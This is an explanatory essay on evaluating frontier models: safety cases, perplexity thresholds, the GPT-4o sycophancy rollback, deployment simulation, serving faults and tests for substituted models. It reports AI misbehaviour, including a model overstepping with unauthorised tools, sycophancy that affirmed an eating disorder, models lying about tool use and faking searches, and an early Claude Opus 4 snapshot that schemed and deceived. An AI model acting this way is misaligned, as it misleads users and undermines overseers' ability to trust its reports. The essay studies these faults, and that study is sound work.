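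OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. Several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review these documents. Each should be able to veto the run, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from IT之家.

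A safety case has to show something different at each stage. During research, it covers the training run, and OpenAI now wants evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training instead of only at the end. Once employees use the model, they can give it access to the wider internet, internal messages and the company's code. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* lists the main dangers at this stage as bypassing security restrictions, leaking data and sending sensitive information to unauthorised places. The safety case for internal use therefore has to show that these are unlikely.

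Before external release, the case also has to cover deliberate misuse and hold for far more users. If a model oversteps once in 100,000 tasks, employees may never notice, but customers who give it ten million tasks a day will see it about 100 times each day.

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI gives an idea of the evidence required. It is meant to complement the company's own safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

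- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- People could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record is weak evidence if monitoring would have missed an attempt. If monitoring detects a share d of attempts and finds none in n independent tasks, the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/(nd) instead of 3/n. For 100,000 tasks, that is 3 attempts per 100,000 if monitoring detects all of them, but 30 per 100,000 if it detects one in ten. The third claim can support a later release but not the decision to begin internal use, since no record exists at that point.

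All four claims could be true of a model like GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that uses an unauthorised tool to finish its user's task is overstepping, but not necessarily working against its developers. A safety case for release would need separate evidence on whether the model works against its developers. OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

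### Perplexity as a common threshold

On 30 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed common standards for all developers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman favour using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set the thresholds. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor a model.

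Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n,

and perplexity is e raised to this power. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product is 1/64, so the log-perplexity is (ln 64)/4, or 1.04, and the perplexity is 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

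OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives log-perplexities for several models on OpenAI's internal code. The table converts them into perplexities, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
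| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that pre-training creates a model's latent abilities and that later training mostly brings them out. Benchmarks saturate every few years, but perplexity remains informative. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a certain limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring models. He has not proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The November proposal also does not settle enforcement or the role of governments, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

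### Perplexity compared with training compute

The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk and gives its developer additional duties. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight for each token of training text. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

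A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an auditor can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran. It means the same thing at every company. But it ignores improvements in training methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given ability, a model below the threshold can be as capable as an earlier one above it. Perplexity does reflect such improvements when they occur in pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that a METR researcher, speaking personally, considers perplexity much better than compute alone for that reason.

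Perplexity is harder to compare between companies because it depends on the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. If another model gave the text in the example the same total probability of 1/64, but its tokeniser cut the text into two tokens instead of four, its perplexity would be 8 instead of 2.83, even though the two models would be equally good at predicting the text. thezvi raises the concern that OpenAI's own graph may not correct for a change of tokeniser after GPT-4. Without a correction, a tokeniser that makes fewer tokens would make the newer models look worse than they are. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem.

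Choosing the text is a harder problem. Other companies' models have probably seen less code in OpenAI's style, so OpenAI's internal code would not be a fair test for them. InfoCom notes that outsiders also can't verify the published values. A neutral body could write or collect a secret text and test every model on it, but it would have to decide how much of the text should be code, mathematics or ordinary prose, and the ranking of models could depend on that choice. If the text leaked into training data, perplexity would fall without any gain in ability, just as scores rise on contaminated benchmarks.

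Even a perfectly comparable perplexity value would be only loosely related to danger. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which perplexity, and that step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable, does not lower perplexity. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 scores about the same on OpenAI's graph as GPT-5.2, a far more capable model released almost three years later. A developer at the limit could therefore stop improving its pre-training and keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning. Training compute has a similar weakness, though regulators can at least include reinforcement learning in the total.

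The scale is also uneven. Some text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity can't fall to 0, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the minimum were 0.60, the step from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while the smaller step from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third. Equal steps in log-perplexity could mean very different gains in ability.

Perplexity also can't detect the fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released. Pachocki's measure applies to a model after pre-training, before later training shapes most of its behaviour as an agent. If GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra came from the same pre-trained model, they have the same perplexity by this measure.

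These weaknesses matter less if a regulator uses perplexity only to choose which models need closer testing, which is roughly how the EU uses compute. A false alarm would then lead to some unnecessary tests, and the regulator could use both measures and test any model that crosses either threshold. OpenAI's proposal would go further and stop development at the limit. That decision would have to depend mostly on the other evaluations in the proposal, and OpenAI has yet to say which ones it would use.

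## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and tests on replayed conversations

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on tests for overstepping. In April 2025 the company had no similar test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It released an update that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, and withdrew the update within days.

### From rollout to rollback

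GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

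The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, found that account "relatively thin" but compared the longer one published on 2 May to a good postmortem of a service outage.

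### How training came to favour flattery

During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer leads by

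0.3(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.3 − 0.8w,

so training favours flattery once w exceeds 0.375. At a weight of 0.3, the frank answer still leads by 0.06. Two further changes that each help the flattering answer by 0.04 would look harmless separately but would reverse the order together. OpenAI's early assessment was similar: each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the combination may have tipped the balance. However, the company also evaluated the combined model before launch, so the interaction doesn't explain why nobody stopped it.

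### What the checks measured

| Check | What it examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Expert testers | How the model feels in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
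| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The expert testers did not name sycophancy as the problem, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but that work had not yet produced a test required before release. Managers therefore had to weigh good test results against the testers' vague unease. They trusted the results and released the update, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

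The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because a model trained to earn approval should get more of it whether or not its answers deserve it. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the answers were good. For example, if users preferred the new model in 53% of 1,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 56%. With 100,000 comparisons, the interval would be less than one percentage point wide.

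Sycophancy is also hard to detect in a single answer, because a tester can't tell whether praise for a business plan is deserved without judging the plan. Testers need to compare answers, for example by submitting the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and checking whether the verdict changes. The experts who talked with the model at length may have sensed such a pattern without being able to point to a bad answer. OpenAI would have lost little by spending a few more days turning their unease into a test of this kind.

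After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch on qualitative evidence alone if necessary, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that by its own assessment GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic.

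A test for sycophancy doesn't detect a new tendency that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company often creates such tests when it identifies a fault in a model, so the first model with a new fault may pass the existing tests.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that relies less on guessing the fault in advance. It calls the method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

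1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after removing account identifiers and other identifying information. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for every known kind, and use the share of answers that show it as the forecast for after release.
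5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare.

For example, if someone asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form, the software might keep the conversation through the third question and have GPT-5.4 answer that question.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All used the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The sample excludes users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files. A GPT-5 model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task.

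### What the 92% measures

OpenAI's best-known figure for the method is a directional accuracy of 92%, meaning the simulation correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases. The cases cover only disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before, got seven of the same 13 right. Three of their six misses were for extremism, where they found no bad answers from any of the models and so predicted no change.

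Over all 27 changes in disallowed content, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and the older tests 16 times (59%). The 74% is more relevant to a release decision than the 92% for large changes, because a developer learns only after release whether a change was large. The 92% is also based on only 13 cases, 12 of them right. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from 67% to 99% and assumes that the cases are independent, which related faults in one model probably are not.

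Only four of the 13 predictions were for GPT-5.4, the one model for which the team fixed its forecasts before seeing the outcomes, and all four were right. The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March, before the model's release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but the researchers report that none of them looked at the results until the following day.

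### Errors in the predicted rates

Predicting a rate is harder than predicting a direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault that occurs ten times in 100,000 answers would be about 7 or 15. Some errors were far larger. The table gives rates per 100,000 answers:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
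|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

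The researchers had expected the simulation to beat the simplest possible forecast, that every rate would stay the same. To compare the two, they scored each forecast rate p by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N,

where K is the number of bad answers found among N real ones. A lower score means that the forecast made the actual count less surprising. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 faults but no better on average. It gained a lot on lying about tools, lost about as much on fabricated facts, and lost more on calculator hacking. Among faults whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it came closer than the "no change" forecast in 8 of 11 cases, but "no change" is bound to do badly there.

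The errors might come from changes in what people ask or from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own past conversations. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from the simulation's differences from ChatGPT. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live service, and says it has since fixed this.

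### Rare faults, tools and new users

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has a 90% chance of containing no example. Finding such faults still requires deliberate attacks on the model.

Conversations in which an AI agent used tools are harder to replay. The agent may have read files, run programs and sent requests over a network, and much of what it worked with will have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped many of its own tests with internet access after such incidents.

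OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI employees. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time when the second model had these resources, and 11.6% of the time when it didn't. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. People or a stronger model might still notice differences.

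Replaying past conversations also assumes that future users will make similar requests. A more capable model may attract people with new kinds of work, and a new product may lead existing customers to ask for different things. Using the most recent conversations reduces this error, but they won't include requests that nobody has made yet.

Outsiders rarely have access to private conversations, so the researchers repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough independent check.

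### Whether a replay would have caught the GPT-4o update

The sycophancy was common enough for a test on replayed conversations to detect, since users noticed it within two days. For example, if the share of sycophantic answers had doubled from 5% to 10%, replaying about 435 conversations with each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

But OpenAI would have needed a grader for sycophancy, which is not among even the 20 faults in the 2026 study. The two closest faults are encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions. The study forecast that both would become less common than in GPT-5.2, but both became more common. The automatic search for new faults might have found the sycophancy instead. So far it has had one success, and only in hindsight, since it would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out.

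The replay also generates only one new answer per conversation. The older model wrote the earlier answers, so a sycophantic successor would be responding after more balanced replies. The simulation could not show how a user's confidence in a bad idea grows over ten flattering replies.

### Anthropic's advice, applied to sycophancy

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) sets out how to design, run and report tests of this kind. It warns against relying on refusal rates, the share of sensitive requests that a model refuses. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score but leave a person in crisis without help. This is a failure of construct validity, as in some coding benchmarks. Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

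A refusal rate doesn't measure sycophancy, because the user asks for nothing forbidden and the flattering model refuses nothing. It still makes sense to count errors in both directions, with needless disagreement replacing needless refusal. Suppose model A endorses 90% of good business plans and 60% of bad ones, model B endorses 85% and 20%, and model C endorses none. A test with only bad plans would rank C first. But B is the best judge, because the gap between its two rates is 65 points, compared with 30 for A and zero for C.

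Anthropic also considers single questions insufficient. Ryan reports that people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and that a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. A user who keeps insisting may also push a model into sycophancy. If a model has an independent 10% chance of giving in to an unfounded objection at each message, it has a 41% chance of giving in at least once in five messages. OpenAI found little benefit from simulating several turns, but its replays already included the earlier part of each conversation, and it was estimating average rates, not how a model responds to persistence.

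The third recommendation is to check automated graders against human experts. Suppose a grader recognises 90% of sycophantic answers but also flags 5% of honest ones. If 2% of a model's answers are sycophantic, the grader will flag 6.7% of all answers. If the true share doubles to 4%, it will flag 8.4%, so the doubling will look like an increase of about a quarter.

Such false alarms matter even more at the low rates in OpenAI's study. A grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000 would produce about 100 false cases per 100,000 answers, three times the reported rate of emotional reliance. OpenAI had validated its graders beforehand. A match between the forecast and the later rate doesn't add evidence that the graders are accurate, because the same grader produces both numbers and can make the same mistakes in each.

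The choice of experts also matters. Users' approval misled OpenAI in April 2025, so the standard for grading sycophancy should not come from people who only say which answer they prefer. For a business plan, the reference should come from someone who can tell whether the plan would work.

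## Whether the model that was tested is the model users get

The largest errors in OpenAI's replay study arose because its test software generated answers differently from live ChatGPT. Differences like this can make any test a poor guide to the live service. A model with the same weights may give different answers on different computers, and a developer may release a later checkpoint than the one it tested. Many customers use a model through another company, which may run it differently or substitute a cheaper one without telling them.

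### Three faults in the service behind Claude

In August and early September 2025, some Claude users got noticeably worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to three faults in the systems that run its models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium accelerators.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would handle texts of up to a million tokens. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers made it far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too, so the error affected some people much more than others. About 30% of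 those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its TPU servers. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

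The third fault was in the TPU compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for the chip. Before Claude picks its next token at random, the software narrows the choice to the most likely tokens. It used a fast approximate method to find them, and a bug in the compiler sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for a related problem had been hiding the bug. In late August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it also affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. It does not say what share of requests the second or third fault affected.

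Anthropic's usual checks (benchmarks, safety tests and trials with small groups of users) missed all three, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The results were also too noisy. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.3 points either way. Sending 0.8% of the questions to the wrong server would lower the score by only 0.6 points, even if all of those answers were wrong.

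Each fault was also hard to find for different reasons. The routing error occurred in live traffic, where Anthropic was not running its quality tests continuously. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process only afterwards. The compiler bug appeared only with certain settings and could appear or disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools, much like the chip defects that short tests rarely reproduce. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company has since replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

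### Why identical weights give different answers

Even without a fault, the same weights can produce different answers because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

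A language model does billions of additions for every token, and rounding differences in them usually have no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that a model's answer to the same prompt can depend on how many other people are using the server. The server processes requests together in batches. When a batch is small, the software may split one long sum among several of the GPU's processing units to keep them busy. This changes the order of addition, which can slightly change the result. Varying answers are often blamed on processing units finishing in an unpredictable order, but the paper shows that this is mostly not the cause in text generation,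 since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. It set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero, so the model should always have picked the most likely token. The model still produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

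Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the operations so that each sum always runs in the same order, whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds with this method and 26 without it. The method makes results repeatable on a single installation, but a different type of GPU or software version may still give different results.

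Reduced precision can cause larger changes. To save memory, a provider may quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, and four bits only 16. Compilers can change the precision too. In the problem that Anthropic worked around in December 2024, the compiler had converted some 16-bit calculations to 32-bit ones to make them faster. Parts of the program then got different results for which token was most likely, and the program sometimes excluded the most likely token from the choice.

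### Kimi and the companies that host it

Anyone can download an open model and sell access to it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that a provider may quantize the model, train it further, alter users' prompts or send some requests to a related model, all under the same name.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran into this problem with its open Kimi models. Its first checker, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a fixed set of conversations to a vendor and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks when the model calls a tool, such as a search engine, and whether the call has the right format. Some vendors reached only 61% to 72% similarity on rough measures of this behaviour, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

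A vendor can score this low without cheating. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular free program for serving language models. On the verifier's 4,000 requests, the developer's first attempt produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. Most of the failures occurred because the software left out a marker that shows where the model's answer should begin. The software also inserted stray code into the prompt wherever an earlier message was empty, and it discarded some usable calls because their labels had a slightly unusual format.

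Fixes to the prompt template raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Another 318 still failed the format check, partly because the model called tools that were not available. Moonshot's service has extra software that prevents such calls. The fixes did not change the weights, so the model's tool use depended heavily on the software around it, just as coding scores depend on the harness.

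Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader verifier that the company released with its K2.6 model. The verifier first checks that the vendor enforces the right settings, because Moonshot had traced many odd benchmark scores to wrong settings. It then tests text recognition, image processing, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers are meant to reveal damage from quantization that doesn't show in short ones. The full run takes about 15 hours on 16 GPUs.

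Moonshot sells access to Kimi itself, so it is grading its competitors. All the tests except the programming test are public, so vendors can repeat them. But publishing them also makes cheating easier. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that a dishonest provider could keep a list of the public test prompts, answer those with the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one. A test that used only prompts on that list would not detect this.

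### Comparing two sets of answers

A customer can instead use prompts of their own and compare the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy. The comparison has to be statistical, because even honest answers vary. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed an early version. It collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and counts, for each pair of answers to the same prompt, the positions where both have the same character. The test statistic is

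D = (average match within the trusted answers) + (average match within the provider's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two sets).

If both sources behave alike, answers match about as often across the two sets as within each, and D is close to zero. Suppose a trusted model answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, while the provider's model says "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%. The probability that two answers agree is 0.58 if both come from the trusted model, 0.82 if both come from the provider's, and 0.66 if one comes from each. D is then 0.58 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.66, or 0.08. To check whether chance could explain this value, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time.

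In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the researchers' test had a median hit rate of 77.4% for models they had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text). In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints (each a single model offered by a single provider) that claimed to serve Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One Llama model from Perplexity differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

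Outputs can differ in wording without being worse. On programming problems, D explained only about 39% of the variation in how far providers' accuracy differed. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues say they did not share the results with any tested provider before publication.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the method less reliable. It detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%. It also measured large differences between unaltered copies of the same model running on different software, so it can raise false alarms.

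### Newer tests and their blind spots

Testers can address these problems by removing the randomness. A computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the provider and tester use the same seed, an honest provider should choose almost the same tokens as the tester's copy. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Their test distinguished 4-bit from 16-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It was weaker for one model when the honest comparison group included several types of GPU. In that case, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a small change in temperature. The tester needs a copy of the weights and a provider willing to use an agreed seed or a temperature of zero.

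Customers of a closed model have no trusted copy to compare the service with, but they can check whether it changes over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months by requesting a single token and recording the probabilities the service reported for it. This costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. The monitoring found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also relies on the first token of each answer. Such methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether the new version is worse.

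Partial substitution is harder to detect. If a provider sends a share ε of requests to another model, and a share q of that model's answers look suspicious, a tester needs about 3/(εq) requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one suspicious answer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a general version of this formula. With ε at 10% and q at 30%, the tester needs about 100 requests. In practice the tester needs more, because some answers from the advertised model look suspicious too.

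Honest providers also choose different temperatures, default instructions and penalties for repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. The tester uses a trusted copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. Different settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the software first finds the temperature that best fits the whole set. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and compares that count with the limit for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

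On 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They had to judge honesty from the providers' documentation and a short test of the settings, so an undisclosed substitution could have slipped into this group. The table gives the hit rate when another model replaced Qwen3.8-27B in 10% of 200 requests:

| Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
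|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The test works well for unrelated models but can miss an earlier version of the same model. The last two rows are for the same older model served by two companies, so the hit rate depends on the substitute's settings as well as its weights. The researchers adapted two earlier tests, including that of Gao and colleagues, to tolerate the same honest variation. In the short-answer trials, the adapted tests had a hit rate of zero for the main substitutes.

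These tests now cost little. The 200 requests cost less than $0.16. *Forty Questions* (2026) tested 96 endpoints for $7.20 in total by asking for one-word answers and comparing each endpoint with other providers of the same model. A regulator or a large customer could afford to run such tests every week, with new prompts each time.

### When testers get a different checkpoint

All of these tests compare a service with a model that someone has chosen as the reference. A safety test may have used a different checkpoint from that reference.

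In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. The snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic reported this advice in the system card for the released model. It had seen similar behaviour in its own tests of early snapshots, and said the model had been too ready to obey harmful system prompts. It believed further training had largely solved the problem. Readers therefore had an outside assessment of a version they could not use, and had to rely mainly on Anthropic to learn how much the released version had improved.

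In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score from LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. The experimental version ranked second, and the public version ranked about 32nd when it was later added to the leaderboard. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

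Recent system cards give some of this information. For example, the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card identifies which biology tests used the "helpful-only" checkpoint and which used the final model. But readers cannot tell from a label such as "earlier checkpoint" how much the model changed afterwards.

After Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on programming examples for just 42 steps, their test could detect a change in how it continued Wikipedia articles more than half the time. The change did not necessarily make the model less safe or less capable, but a developer who retrains a model to correct one fault can't assume that its other behaviour has stayed the same. Repeating a few of the earlier tests on the final checkpoint would show whether the main results still hold.

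### Identical files and identical behaviour

A cryptographic hash can identify which checkpoint a tester had. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called its hash. Changing a single bit of one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same hash. A developer could publish the hash of every tested checkpoint without revealing the weights. An auditor with access to the company's servers could then calculate the hash of the released file and check whether it matches a published one.

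Matching hashes show that the files are identical, but not that the service gives the same answers. The hash of Kimi K2's weights would have been the same before and after the template fixes, which more than quadrupled the number of valid tool calls. It also would not have revealed the compiler bug that affected Claude. Developers can include templates, settings and software versions in the hash, but the order in which numbers are added would still vary with the batch size, so the answers could still differ.

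Different hashes do not prove that two models behave differently, because saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash but may leave every answer the same. A broken file can also have a valid hash. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of quantized models in public collections, separates whether someone can reproduce a file bit for bit from whether the file works.

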